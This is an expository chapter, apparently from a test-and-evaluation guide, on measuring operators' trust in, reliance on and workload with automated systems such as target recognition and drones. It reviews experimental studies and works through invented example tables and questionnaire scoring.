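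Whether operators should rely on a system in difficult conditions depends on how accurate each of them is in those conditions. Glare on the screen might cut a crew member's accuracy from 95% to 75% but leave the system's at 90%, so relying on the system would be the better choice. Camouflage nets might cut the system's accuracy to 50% but the crew member's only to 90%, in which case the crew member should not rely on it. Students in Pharmer and colleagues' study followed less advice on hard ship encounters than on easy ones, and the aid was in fact much less accurate on the hard ones. A test report should therefore give the accuracy of both operator and system in any condition described as difficult.

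### Risk, workload and disposition in one test

Sometimes the alternative to relying on the system is relying on another person. *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) describes a 2002 mid-air collision in which one pilot followed his automated warning to descend, while the other ignored an automated warning to climb and followed a controller's instruction to descend.

One experiment asked 126 students to choose the safest route for a military convoy. A map of past bombings indicated one route, and an intelligence officer on video recommended another. Students who felt the task was riskier trusted the officer more (a standardised effect of 0.23), but perceived risk did not predict trust in the map. Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less (−0.25). Those who were more trusting in general had more trust in both the officer (0.50) and the map (0.33).

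These are associations between ratings, since everyone did the same task and nobody varied the risk or the workload. Students may have found the task more work because they distrusted the map. The workload questions also had low internal consistency (0.49). Pearson and colleagues report that the three predictors explained 23% of the variation in trust in the map, but their test statistic implies about 17%.

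An earlier convoy experiment, by Lyons and Stokes, did vary the risk, and people relied more on the automated tool when risk was high. Pearson and colleagues criticise its sample of 40 participants as too small. The experiment measured reliance but not trust, and Pearson and colleagues analysed only trust, so neither study can show whether risk affects reliance directly or through trust. Their apparent disagreement about risk may come from measuring different things.

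Whether 40 people are enough depends on the question. If each person works at both levels of risk, a test with 40 people is reasonably sensitive, with an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 0.45 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. A link between disposition and trust is harder to detect because each person supplies only one data point. For the same 80% chance, the correlation must be at least about 0.43 with 40 people, or about 0.25 with 126. Detecting a correlation of 0.22, the average between individual characteristics and trust in robots, would take about 160 people. Few field tests have that many operators, so testers should concentrate on changes within each person and treat any result about disposition as tentative.

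### Choosing the conditions

The tester should start by listing the conditions that change the system's reliability or how serious an error would be. For the target-recognition system, haze and nets change reliability, while farm traffic near the search area makes a false report more serious. The tester can leave out the time of day if it changes neither.

The test should include at least the extremes, because the clearest difference in use in Patton's second experiment was between five ships and 20. Patton chose that comparison after finding no clear overall effect, which makes it weaker evidence. Testers should therefore name the extremes in advance. They should also test each level of reliability at each level of cost. If operators see only clear images at low cost and hazy ones at high cost, testers can't tell which of the two changed their behaviour.

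Operators must also notice the difference between conditions. Patton tried to make 15 ships seem harder to one group by showing them two ships first, and easier to another by showing them 28, but the groups rated the difficulty of 15 ships about the same, at 3.97 and 4.15. Asking operators how risky and how hard each condition felt shows whether they noticed the intended differences. The order of conditions should vary between operators, because people in the truck experiment who had first worked by hand were more likely to turn on the alert later.

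The invented results below show trust and reliance separately for each condition. An operator searching by hand is right 95% of the time and takes an extra minute per image. The system is right 95% of the time on clear images and 60% in thick haze. The penalty for an error is equivalent to two minutes of search when risk is low and 50 minutes when risk is high.

| Condition | Trust (1 to 7) | Boxes accepted without a check | What the cost rule recommends |
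|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, low cost | 5.8 | 85% | Accept |
| Clear, high cost | 5.7 | 55% | Accept |
| Thick haze, low cost | 4.9 | 75% | Accept |
| Thick haze, high cost | 4.8 | 45% | Check by hand |

Making errors more serious cut reliance by 30 percentage points on both clear and hazy images. Trust barely changed, so the effect on reliance was direct rather than through trust. The crew were wrong to rely less on the system for clear images, because their own checks were no more accurate. Haze lowered trust by 0.9 points but reliance by only 10 percentage points, and the crew still accepted nearly half of the boxes in hazy images unchecked when errors were more serious. With equal numbers of images in each condition, overall reliance is 65%, below the 75% that the rule recommends. This suggests that the crew are slightly too cautious, although their most serious errors come from accepting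 boxes in hazy images.

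## Measuring workload and usability

Workload and usability can also change what operators do while their trust stays the same. Suppose the target-recognition system draws eight boxes a minute, a crew member needs five seconds to examine each one, and radio calls take another 15 seconds. The work takes 55 seconds of every minute, so the crew member can examine every box. If radio calls grow to 40 seconds a minute, the crew member has time to examine only four boxes and accepts the other four unexamined. The log would show much heavier reliance, although the crew member's trust in the system has not changed.

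*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2004 study by Biros and colleagues in which people generally used automation more when they trusted it more. A heavier workload weakened this link, and people then used automation even when they trusted it little.

Operators can also leave a trusted system off because it is awkward to use. If it takes 90 seconds to start and saves 10 seconds per image, it saves time only after nine images, so a crew member with five images left has good reason not to use it.

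### How workload affects monitoring

Porter and colleagues describe performance as a plateau that spans a wide middle range of workload and drops steeply at each end. Operators run out of capacity when workload is too high and become bored and inattentive when it is too low. Good results therefore don't show how close an operator is to either limit. Two crews may both find 90% of the launchers even though only one could cope with more radio traffic.

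Overloaded operators drop tasks, and monitoring is easy to drop because the system keeps running without it. Patton reviews two experiments that show this. In one, by Zhang and Yang, a heavier task load changed neither trust nor reliance, but people spent less time looking at the automated task. In the other, by Karpinsky and colleagues, people looked at the automation less as their workload rose, even though their trust fell. Lower trust normally makes people look more, so lack of time probably outweighed that effect.

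It isn't always bad for an operator to stop monitoring a system. Porter and colleagues note that a system may save no work in quiet periods, when the operator watches everything it does, but in busy periods it may continue a task the operator would otherwise abandon. Dropping the monitoring is much more serious when the operator is there to stop the system's mistakes. A supervisor who glances at each of six drones once a minute will miss about half of the requests that stay open for 30 seconds. Porter and colleagues say the human in such an arrangement has no meaningful control. They advise extreme scepticism when a programme proposes human oversight as a late fix for a system's faults, and want the programme to demonstrate that the oversight works.

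A test needs busy periods to show whether operators stop monitoring the autonomous teammate, and long quiet periods to show whether they become complacent. According to Porter and colleagues, operational tests often include only fairly undemanding scenarios.

Autonomy can also replace the work of doing a task with the work of managing the system. A crew member might take 60 seconds to search an image by hand. With the system, they might spend 15 seconds entering the search area, 20 checking boxes and 25 clearing messages, and save no time. This may help explain why US Army researchers found that reliance did not lower perceived workload.

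### Rating workload with the NASA Task Load Index

The most common workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. Respondents rate six aspects of a task, usually from 0 to 100. A high rating on the performance scale means poor performance, so a higher rating on any of the six scales raises the workload score.

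In the full version, respondents also compare the six aspects in 15 pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. An aspect's weight is the number of times they choose it. The table shows an invented crew member's answers after searching by hand and after searching with the system.

| Aspect | Weight | By hand | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 70 | 80 |
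| Physical demand | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Time pressure | 4 | 70 | 60 |
| Performance (high = poor) | 3 | 40 | 35 |
| Effort | 2 | 70 | 60 |
| Frustration | 1 | 20 | 55 |

The raw score is the average of the six ratings, 300/6 = 50 in both cases. For the weighted score, the tester multiplies each rating by its weight, adds the results and divides by 15. This gives 910/15 = 60.7 by hand and 920/15 = 61.3 with the system. The overall scores barely differ, but the separate ratings show less time pressure and effort, more mental demand and far more frustration with the system, as one might expect when someone goes from searching images to managing software.

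Many researchers skip the weights. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) explains that collecting them takes time and that raw and weighted scores have correlated highly in some studies. For most tests, the raw score and the six separate ratings are enough, as long as the tester reports which version they used.

According to NASA, the questionnaire came out of a three-year programme with more than 40 experiments. However, the HRI Scale Database's entry, *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), notes that the original publication reported a test of validity but no test of reliability or of whether the six ratings belong together. The single frustration question also covers feeling insecure, irritated and stressed. Operators who distrust a system may well feel insecure while using it, so part of any correlation between workload and trust could come from this question. A tester can check by recalculating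 the correlation without it.

People also rate their workload from memory, and Patton suggests that they may not register it accurately when a task is very hard. In Patton's third experiment, participants in the ship task answered a single workload question on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average rating rose from 2.59 with two ships to 3.15 with 15. With 28 ships it rose only to 3.23, although their accuracy fell again.

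### Secondary tasks and response times

A secondary task measures how much spare capacity the main task leaves. For example, the crew member searches images as well as they can while pressing a button whenever a tone sounds. Suppose the median response time is 0.45 seconds with no search task, 0.80 seconds when searching by hand and 0.65 seconds when searching with the system. Searching by hand adds 0.35 seconds and searching with the system adds 0.20 seconds, so the system removes about 40% of the slowdown.

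The tester should count missed tones as well, because an overloaded operator may respond quickly to a few tones and ignore the rest. The tester should also record how many launchers the operator finds, because someone who neglects the search to listen for tones will appear to have plenty of spare capacity. The tones themselves add work, so it is better to use a task that is already part of the job, such as answering radio calls, or to play the tones in only some of the runs.

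Response times to the system's own prompts are harder to interpret. A crew member who takes eight seconds to act on a box may be overloaded, or may distrust the system and be checking the box carefully. Patton notes that people respond more slowly to systems that give many false alarms, an effect unrelated to workload.

### Measuring usability

Porter and colleagues divide usability into utility, which is whether the system can do what the operator needs, and ease of use, which is how little effort it takes to get the system to do it. A tester can ask operators to rate each from 1 to 7. The two ratings should stay separate, because a system that an operator finds useful but hard to use (6 for utility, 2 for ease of use) has the same average, 4, as one the operator finds easy to use but not very useful (2 and 6).

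John Brooke's System Usability Scale is a common questionnaire with ten statements, which respondents rate from 1 to 5. The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable. The tester subtracts 1 from each odd-numbered answer, subtracts each even-numbered answer from 5, adds up the results and multiplies the total by 2.5. For example, if a crew member answers 4, 4, 4, 3 and 4 to the odd-numbered statements, those answers contribute 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 14. Answers of 2, 3, 2, 2 and 3 to the even-numbered statements contribute 3 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 13. The score is 27 × 2.5 = 67.5 out of 100.

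This score is close to the average of 68 that Jeff Sauro found across about 500 studies, and it is not a percentage. It also doesn't identify what is wrong with the system. Two of the statements overlap with other parts of the model. Wanting to use the system frequently is close to reliance intention, and feeling confident while using it is close to trust. As with TOAST's comfort statement, a tester should check whether any link between usability and trust remains when these two statements are left out.

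Observation can reveal problems that ratings miss. For systems that carry out orders unattended, Porter and colleagues recommend recording how often the system starts a different task from the one the operator intended, and whether the operator can tell which task it is doing. If the system starts the wrong task on three of 40 orders and the operator notices only one of them, the crew has a problem, yet the system could easily still get a good usability score. With so few orders, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 20%. The tester should also log abandoned attempts to start the system, because usage records alone don't show whether someone gave up or never tried.

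People do not necessarily rely more on a system that is easier to use. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) had 134 industrial managers answer questions about the same factory data using either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts. Each manager did three tasks, each harder than the last.

| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
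|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 86% | 81 s | 118 s |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 s | 181 s |
| Hard | 47% | 50% | 380 s | 339 s |

Managers reported a lower workload on the NASA-TLX with the chatbot than with the dashboard on both tasks, though the gap on the hard task was less than half the gap on the easy one. Overall accuracy was 75.6% with the chatbot and 73.0% with the dashboard, a difference that could be due to chance. Managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's, but they were more willing to rely on it after checking with another tool. Figliè and colleagues suggest that a chatbot makes information easier to reach, while a dashboard keeps it in view for comparison and checking.

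The researchers balanced the two groups and assigned people partly at random, so the experiment is good evidence that the interface changed workload. It doesn't show whether workload and trust are related, because the researchers didn't measure trust. The effect of task difficulty is less certain because everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice and tiredness may have contributed. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a newer model might do better on the hard task.

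### Comparing work with and without the system

Porter and colleagues say testers will probably need to run the same task with and without the system to tell whether it reduces workload. The invented results below are for a crew that worked both ways, in quiet and busy periods.

| | Quiet, without | Quiet, with | Busy, without | Busy, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX (raw) | 45 | 47 | 70 | 68 |
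| Launchers found | 90% | 91% | 60% | 80% |
| Boxes examined | – | 95% | – | 45% |

Workload rises about as much with the system as without it when the crew gets busy. A tester who ran only the conditions with the system would see workload rise from 47 to 68 and might blame the system. During busy periods, the system hardly changes workload but raises the share of launchers found from 60% to 80%. The crew also stops examining more than half of the boxes, so the tester should plant some false ones to find out how this affects accuracy.

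Operators need enough practice in both ways of working, or the effort of learning the system will raise its workload scores. The order in which they use the two should vary between operators. Small tests can still miss a useful reduction in workload. If the differences between operators' two NASA-TLX scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, a test with 12 operators would miss a real reduction of seven points about half the time.

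Rebensky and colleagues found a difference of roughly seven points when they gave drones more of the work. Their experiment used four simulated drones, and they analysed data from 41 people. Participants had to identify soldiers as friendly, enemy or neutral and choose a road without enemies for a convoy. Each person flew a five-minute mission in each of four modes, in varying order. The drones detected about 92% of targets and labelled about 92% of those correctly.

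| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who labels the target | Person | Person, after a suggestion | Drone, then person confirms | Drone, and person may change it |
| NASA-TLX | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Targets correct | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| People who chose the wrong road | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Suggestions alone saved almost no work, because people still had to examine each picture and choose a label. Some participants said they had to trust the drone when they had no time to check its advice. Workload fell when the drones filled in the labels themselves. But more people left wrong labels uncorrected as the drones did more, most commonly in veto mode. The drones missed two of 26 targets and mislabelled two more, so someone who never checked would have got 22 right, or 85%. People in veto mode scored only about four percentage points higher than that.

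Even in the manual mode, the drones flew themselves and found targets, so the experiment had no condition without the system. It shows what happens when drones take over more of the labelling, but not whether having drones reduces workload.

The study by Rebensky and colleagues gives no evidence that workload affects trust or that trust affects workload. Trust did not clearly differ between modes (p = 0.26), but a lighter workload could have raised trust while the drones' larger role lowered it. The researchers also excluded six people with extreme trust or distrust scores. They measured distrust by counting the pictures participants took themselves, but that count also depends on spare time. They acknowledge that participants in manual mode may have been too busy to take more.

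### Whether workload changes trust or trust changes workload

Workload could lower trust by leaving operators confused or annoyed, or raise it by making them grateful for the system's help. Trust could also change workload, because operators who distrust a system have more to check. A correlation between workload and trust ratings doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

To test whether workload changes trust, a tester has to vary the load without changing the system or how much better it is than the operator. Adding radio calls does this fairly well. Patton's truck experiment came close to this, because harder package codes added to the students' work while the truck alert stayed the same. The average workload rating rose from 3.33 to 3.55 out of 5, and the share of trucks dispatched on time fell from 63% to 57%. Trust was 5.49 out of 10 with easy codes and 5.35 with hard ones,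 a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The design can test workload's effect on trust, but the change in workload was too small to rule out an effect under real pressure.

*Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (Hao Guo, Bangan Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer rise in trust, though the cause is less clear. Fifty-four participants took turns with an automatic controller to stack ten blocks with a robot arm. Each did the task three times, in random order, watching the blocks directly, through cameras, or through cameras with an inverted picture. Trust was higher after the inverted task than after the direct one, both on a questionnaire (p = 0.049) and in an economic game used as a behavioural measure (p = 0.021).

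The inverted picture made the task more demanding, but also made participants worse at it. They took about seven times as long as the robot to complete a step, while the robot performed as well as before. They may have trusted the robot more because it now seemed much better at the task than they were. The design supports the conclusion that the harder task affected trust, but it cannot establish that workload was the cause.

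In the inverted task, the relationship was reversed. People whose workload had risen more since the start tended to gain less trust, and each extra point of workload was associated with 0.71 fewer points of trust on the questionnaire. This is a correlation between people, so it doesn't show whether either caused the other. The strain may have made some people wary, or wary people may have found working with the robot more of a strain.

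Patton's ship experiments are more about workload and use than workload and trust. Patton writes in the dissertation's abstract that perceived workload influenced use of the aid, but the detailed results are mixed. Average workload ratings and use both rose as the number of ships increased, but how difficult individuals found the task was almost uncorrelated with how often they used the aid (−0.009). In the analysis that separated the number of ships from self-confidence, each additional ship raised the odds of using the aid by about 6%, but the workload rating had no clear effect. Because Patton set the number of ships, the experiment supports an effect of task load on use. It cannot show whether feeling busy caused that effect, and it doesn't support the claim that workload affects trust or that trust affects workload.

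None of these studies varied trust to see whether workload changed, so the idea that distrust creates work remains largely untested. A tester could vary trust as before, by showing only half of the operators the system's record, and then give everyone the same images. If the record raises trust, and the operators who saw it examine fewer boxes and respond faster to radio calls, that would support the idea that trust affects workload. The tester would still need to check that these operators had not simply learned from the record which boxes to skip.

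## Testing whether trust predicts what operators do

The last two links in the chain run from trust to reliance intention and from that intention to reliance. A crew member who trusts the target-recognition system may say they would report a launcher based on its output alone, and then check every box by hand. Researchers have tested the link from trust to intention mainly with surveys, and have usually left intention out of studies of behaviour. Trust predicts stated intentions very well and behaviour much less well.

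### From trust to reliance intention

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) measured reliance intention by asking people to rate three statements from 1 to 7. The statements were variations on "I would follow the system's recommendation", covering what people expected to do, would do and would like to do.

In each of two studies, 270 people read a short story about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a third application (a medical app in one study, a flight-booking app in the other). The system had served the user well in only half of the stories. In the other stories, for instance, one assistant had recommended a phone plan with poor reception, and another had put plans from companies that had paid at the top of its list. Participants then completed the Jian scale and rated their intentions.

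The story and the participants' characteristics alone accounted for 32% to 64% of the variation in intention, depending on the study and the application. Adding trust scores raised this to between 70% and 88%. In several analyses, propensity to trust machines predicted intention only when the researchers left out trust scores. The chain implies this result, because disposition should affect intention through trust.

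These links may be stronger than they would be in practice, because nobody used the systems or had anything at stake. Participants also rated trust and intention one after the other, on similar scales, about the same story. Ratings of "I can trust the system" correlated with intention at 0.81 to 0.92, about as closely as with the total trust score (0.84 to 0.91), so the two questionnaires may have measured almost the same thing. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always act on their intentions, for example because of social influences or the difficulty of the act, and they call for tests with actual behaviour.

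The same paper introduces the three-item version of the Jian scale, which asks whether respondents are confident in the system, find it reliable and can trust it. Two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, compared it with the full scale. Analyses using the short version accounted for 85% and 88% of the variation in intention, compared with 80% and 76% for those using the full scale. The researchers had chosen the three items partly because they correlated strongly with intention, so some of the short version's success came from how its items were selected.

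*When To Seek Help* (2024) reports a looser relationship between trust and reliance, both measured by survey. Each extra point of trust was associated with 0.63 extra points of reliance, and reliance ratings varied more among people with low trust.

Lyons and Guznov developed a longer, ten-item scale of reliance intentions. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, used six of its items and also recorded behaviour. In each of three simulated missions, 24 students searched 40 sites for threats. At each site, a robot recommended whether to send in an armoured vehicle first, which was safer but slower. In one mission, the robot learned how the student weighed safety against time and adopted the same priorities. In another, it learned the student's priorities but kept its own, and in the third it kept its own without learning the student's.

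| Robot's strategy | Average trust (0 to 1) | Reliance intention (seven-point scale) | Recommendations followed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not learn the student's priorities | 0.42 | 2.16 | 28.2 (70%) |
| Learns them but keeps its own | 0.45 | 2.38 | 28.7 (72%) |
| Learns and adopts them | 0.65 | 3.58 | 35.6 (89%) |

Trust, intention and behaviour rose together, as the chain predicts. But the students seem to have made similar choices in all three missions, because they usually had enough information to decide for themselves. The adapting robot may have recommended what they were going to do anyway.

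A rule that Bhat and colleagues used in their simulations shows how much this could matter. If *t* is trust and *p* is the chance that a person would choose the recommended action on their own judgement, then

> chance of following the recommendation = *t* + (1 − *t*) × *p*

With trust at 0.42 and *p* at 0.5, the rule gives 71% agreement. If *p* rises to 0.8 at the same trust, it gives 88%. Better-matched recommendations could therefore account for nearly all of the increase in agreement, even if trust had no effect. Measures based only on disagreements, such as the switch fraction, avoid this problem.

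### The Helper experiment

Porter and Fealing tested whether TOAST scores predict real choices in an online experiment with a simulated system called Helper. Participants sorted pictures of ammunition, assigning full cartridges to soldiers and empty casings to a warehouse. Helper was right 90% of the time for half the participants and 60% for the other half. Within each half, some first read an explanation of how Helper worked and others read a placebo text of similar length. The analysis covered 294 people, with 73 or 74 in each of the four groups.

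After training, participants had five minutes to complete up to 60 single trials. In each trial, Helper announced where it would send a hidden object. Participants could do nothing and let Helper go ahead, or press the space bar, wait one second and sort the object themselves. Each correct decision earned one point, whether Helper or the participant made it.

Participants then went through up to 15 blocks of four objects, again with a five-minute limit. Before each block, they saw the penalty for each error, which ranged from 1 to 100 points, and chose whether they or Helper would sort all four objects. They completed TOAST before training, after the single trials and after the blocks.

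| Average TOAST score (1 to 7) | Before training | After single trials | After blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper right 90% of the time | 5.52 | 5.57 | 5.27 |
| Helper right 60% of the time | 5.59 | 5.20 | 4.96 |

After the single trials, trust fell only among people with the poor Helper, but after the blocks it fell by similar amounts in both groups. Participants could not take over partway through a block, and they now lost points for errors, so either change might explain the second drop. Porter and Fealing propose further trials to separate the effects of these changes.

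By the end, the poor Helper scored only 0.31 points lower than the good one, although it made four times as many errors. The gap was 0.50 on the performance statements and 0.07 on the understanding statements, so the combined score understated the difference on performance.

On average, participants settled into a steady pattern of using Helper by trial 15.4, out of about 49 completed trials, but few people were close to this average. 125 people had a steady pattern from the first trial, and 36 never settled into one. Starting with a steady pattern was more common with the good Helper (78 of 147 people) than with the poor one (47 of 147), probably because people with the poor one had more reason to change their approach.

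In the blocks, the share of people who chose to sort by hand rose from 56% at the lowest penalty to at most 69% at higher ones. Porter and Fealing calculated how steeply each person's choice to sort by hand rose with the logarithm of the penalty. This slope had a correlation of −0.03 with the person's final TOAST score. With 294 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.08, which rules out all but a weak relationship.

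The slope measures how strongly the penalty affected people's choices, not how much they relied on Helper. The table shows the slopes of four invented participants who each complete all 15 blocks.

| When the participant uses Helper | Blocks given to Helper | Average rise in manual choice when the penalty doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 15 of 15 | 0 points |
| Never | 0 of 15 | 0 points |
| When the penalty is below 5 | 4 of 15 | 19 percentage points |
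| When the penalty is below 20 | 10 of 15 | 19 percentage points |

The first two participants have the same slope, although one relies on Helper completely and the other not at all. The last two also have nearly identical slopes, although one gives Helper more than twice as many blocks. If trust makes people keep using Helper at higher penalties, the slope could fail to show this effect at all. A better test would be to compare TOAST scores with the number of blocks each person gave to Helper, separately for the good and the poor version.

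The bonus scheme may also have weakened the effect of the penalties. Participants with the good Helper earned 50 cents if they lost no more than 10 points across the blocks. A single error in any of the seven blocks with penalties of 12 or more cost them the bonus, and after that they had no financial reason to avoid penalties. Across both versions, only 36 of the 294 people earned this bonus.

Of the 419 people who started the experiment, 120 left early, and 63% of those who left were in the groups that read the explanation. Since the final groups were equal in size, about a third of the people who got the explanation must have left, compared with under a quarter of those who got the placebo text. Those who stayed may have been unusually patient or interested, especially in the explanation groups, so comparing the two texts would be risky. Porter and Fealing conclude that understanding a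 well-performing system is the key to maintaining trust, but they report comparisons between the good and the poor Helper, not between the two texts.

Participant dropout matters less for the correlation with the slope, because Porter and Fealing calculated that correlation across everyone who finished. Dropout could still have changed the result if, for instance, many of those who left distrusted Helper and would have abandoned it as soon as the penalties rose.

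### Army aviators in a simulated cockpit

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested people much more like the real operators of a military system. Their 17 US Army aviators averaged about 2,190 flight hours. In four trials of about five minutes each, they handled four tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and answering communications. They could turn on automation for any task at any time. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

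The aviators rated their general propensity to trust automation (trait trust) before the trials and completed the Jian scale (state trust) after each one. Ranes and colleagues recorded three kinds of behaviour. Delegation was turning the automation on without a prompt. Compliance was turning it on after a prompt, which appeared when performance on a task fell too low. Reliance, defined more narrowly than in the chain, was the share of time the automation was on.

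| Behaviour | Did trait trust predict it? | Did state trust predict it? | What did predict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | No (p = 0.74) | No (p = 0.99) | Type of task |
| Compliance | No (p = 0.72) | No (p = 0.39) | Higher workload |
| Time with automation on | No (p > 0.48) | No (p > 0.48) | Delegation, and to a lesser extent compliance |

Aviators with higher trait trust reported higher state trust, although the evidence was borderline (p = 0.047). Delegation varied greatly between tasks. Aviators had 68 opportunities to delegate each task (17 aviators, four trials each). They delegated resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they followed prompts and 15.9 when they did not.

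Each additional 10% of the time with the automation on was associated with 1.06 more points on the task score. Workload ratings were no lower, and Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators still felt they had to watch the automation. The aviators used it about equally at both levels of reliability, possibly because they considered 70% reliability good enough when they had four tasks to manage.

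Ranes and colleagues describe a "belief-behavior gap" and conclude that trust questionnaires alone cannot predict whether aviators will use automation. The evidence for a gap is weaker than their conclusion implies. If the true correlation between aviators' trust and their use of automation were 0.4, a comparison of 17 people would fail to detect it about two times in three. Four state ratings per person add some information, but not enough to rule out a moderate link. The results for task type and workload are stronger because each aviator provided many comparisons.

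The researchers also argue that operators use automation for longer when they have chosen it themselves, because delegation was more closely tied to time in use than compliance was. Timing could explain this result just as well. An aviator can delegate a task in the first second of a trial but can comply only once a prompt arrives, after performance has dropped, which leaves less time for the automation to run.

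Ranes and colleagues recommend measuring behaviour more and relying less on questionnaires, which is good advice for finding out whether operators will use a system. But they also treat delegation, compliance and reliance as behavioural measures of trust, even though in their own study delegation depended on the task and compliance depended on workload.

### How strong the link is across studies

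Patton collected published correlations between trust and behaviour. The 25 correlations between trust ratings and the use of automation or agreement with it averaged 0.15, which means trust ratings accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. If the share of boxes that crew members accept has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, someone whose trust is one standard deviation above average would be expected to accept a share only 3 percentage points above average.

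The correlations ranged from −0.23, in a sample of only 18 people, to 0.71, in a sample of only six. The seven correlations based on at least 100 people averaged about 0.20. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, conclude that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

These figures compare one person with another. The results seem to support the chain better when researchers vary the system's reliability. Patton found that trust and use both tended to rise and fall with reliability. Several mediation studies also suggest that reliability affects behaviour partly through trust.

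A relationship between trust and behaviour can hold for every operator and still disappear when a tester compares operators. In the invented example below, each crew member's acceptance rate for boxes falls by 20 percentage points when their trust drops by one point. But crew member B trusts the system less than A and still accepts more boxes, perhaps because B has less confidence in their own eyesight.

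| | Trust, clear | Boxes accepted, clear | Trust, haze | Boxes accepted, haze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew member A | 6 | 70% | 5 | 50% |
| Crew member B | 4 | 90% | 3 | 70% |

The link may also be stronger for monitoring than for use. In two eye-movement studies that Patton reviewed, people with more trust looked at the automation less. The average correlation was −0.31, a rough figure because the studies had only 41 participants in total. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern when they combined three experiments in *Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation*. People checked the automation less often when they trusted its performance more, but trust in its process or purpose made no such difference. A crew member with more trust might therefore spend less time looking at each box, even if they accept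 the same number.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) found a stronger link by asking about trust after every decision. Doctors diagnosed 30 simulated patients with advice from a simulated AI. For each patient, they gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, made a final choice and learned the right answer. Then they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each rating with what the doctor did on the next case.

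| Trust before the case | Mistake | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| High | Accepting a wrong AI diagnosis | 26% |
| Not high | Accepting a wrong AI diagnosis | 8% |
| Low | Rejecting a correct AI diagnosis | 68% |
| Not low | Rejecting a correct AI diagnosis | 40% |

The doctors rated their trust before the next case, so what they did on that case cannot have influenced the rating. They had also given the rating recently and were free to accept or reject the advice. But the comparison doesn't prove that trust caused the behaviour. More skilled doctors may both trust the AI less and accept fewer of its mistakes. Doctors who give a low rating may also feel they should reject the next recommendation to be consistent. Srinivasan and Thomason could test the second possibility by asking for ratings after every case in one group and only occasionally in another.

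The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study and the students in Pharmer and colleagues' study also relied more on advice when they had more trust in its source. All three studies measured how people responded to particular recommendations. The aviators and the Helper participants mostly chose whether to hand over a task or a block of work, which also depends on how much effort they would save.

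### Why trust and behaviour can come apart

Trust questions are often much more general than the behaviour they are supposed to predict. The aviators gave the automation one trust rating per trial but delegated one task in 87% of cases and another in 35%, so no single rating could predict both. The Helper participants gave one final rating after making choices at many penalties. But Srinivasan and Thomason also asked about the AI in general and still found a clear link between trust and behaviour, so the timing of a trust question may matter as much as whether it asks about the right case.

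A second possible explanation is that trust varied too little to predict behaviour, though this is unlikely in the two experiments. Final TOAST scores in the Helper experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, and aviators differed in state trust by about 0.9 points per question. A narrower spread would have weakened the correlation between trust and reliance. If the correlation is 0.50 in a whole unit, it would be only about 0.28 in a sample with half the unit's spread in trust. Too little variation in behaviour is a more plausible explanation for some tasks. Aviators delegated resource management on 59 of 68 occasions, so there were few refusals that trust could have predicted.

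Habit could keep behaviour steady while trust changes. Many Helper participants never changed their approach after the first trial, and Lee's pasteurisation operators had lasting preferences for manual or automatic control. However, a steady pattern can also be a considered choice, since someone who knows that Helper is right 90% of the time may sensibly use it on every trial.

If operators must use the system, trust cannot predict whether they use it. That may explain the weak links between trust and behaviour in some military tests, but not in the Helper or aviation experiments, where use was optional. Patton notes Hoff and Bashir's suggestion that trust guides reliance less when operators have less freedom to decide or cannot judge how much the automation is helping.

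Measurement error weakens every correlation, but it probably isn't the main reason the average is low. If trust scores had a reliability of 0.8 and behavioural measures only 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.24.

The evidence is strongest for causes of reliance other than trust. Task type and workload predicted what the aviators did, and in Patton's ship experiment, self-confidence predicted use better than trust did. Under the cost rule, operators can even be right to rely on a system they trust little when errors have minor consequences, so a weak correlation between trust and reliance does not mean that they are behaving badly.

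A tester can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The questions are too general | Ask half of the operators about the system overall and half about the condition they are about to face | The specific ratings predict behaviour better |
| Trust varies too little | Include operators with a wider range of trust in the same system | The correlation grows |
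| Habit | Start some runs with the system on and others with it off | Operators tend to keep the starting setting, whatever their trust |
| Compulsory use | Make use optional in some runs | Trust predicts use in those runs |
| Other causes | Change the workload or the cost of errors, but not the system | Reliance changes while trust stays the same |

To test whether trust affects use, the tester needs differences in trust among operators of the same system, preferably created by showing only some of them its record. Comparing a good system with a poor one is not enough, because operators might trust the good system more but use it more only because it saves them time.

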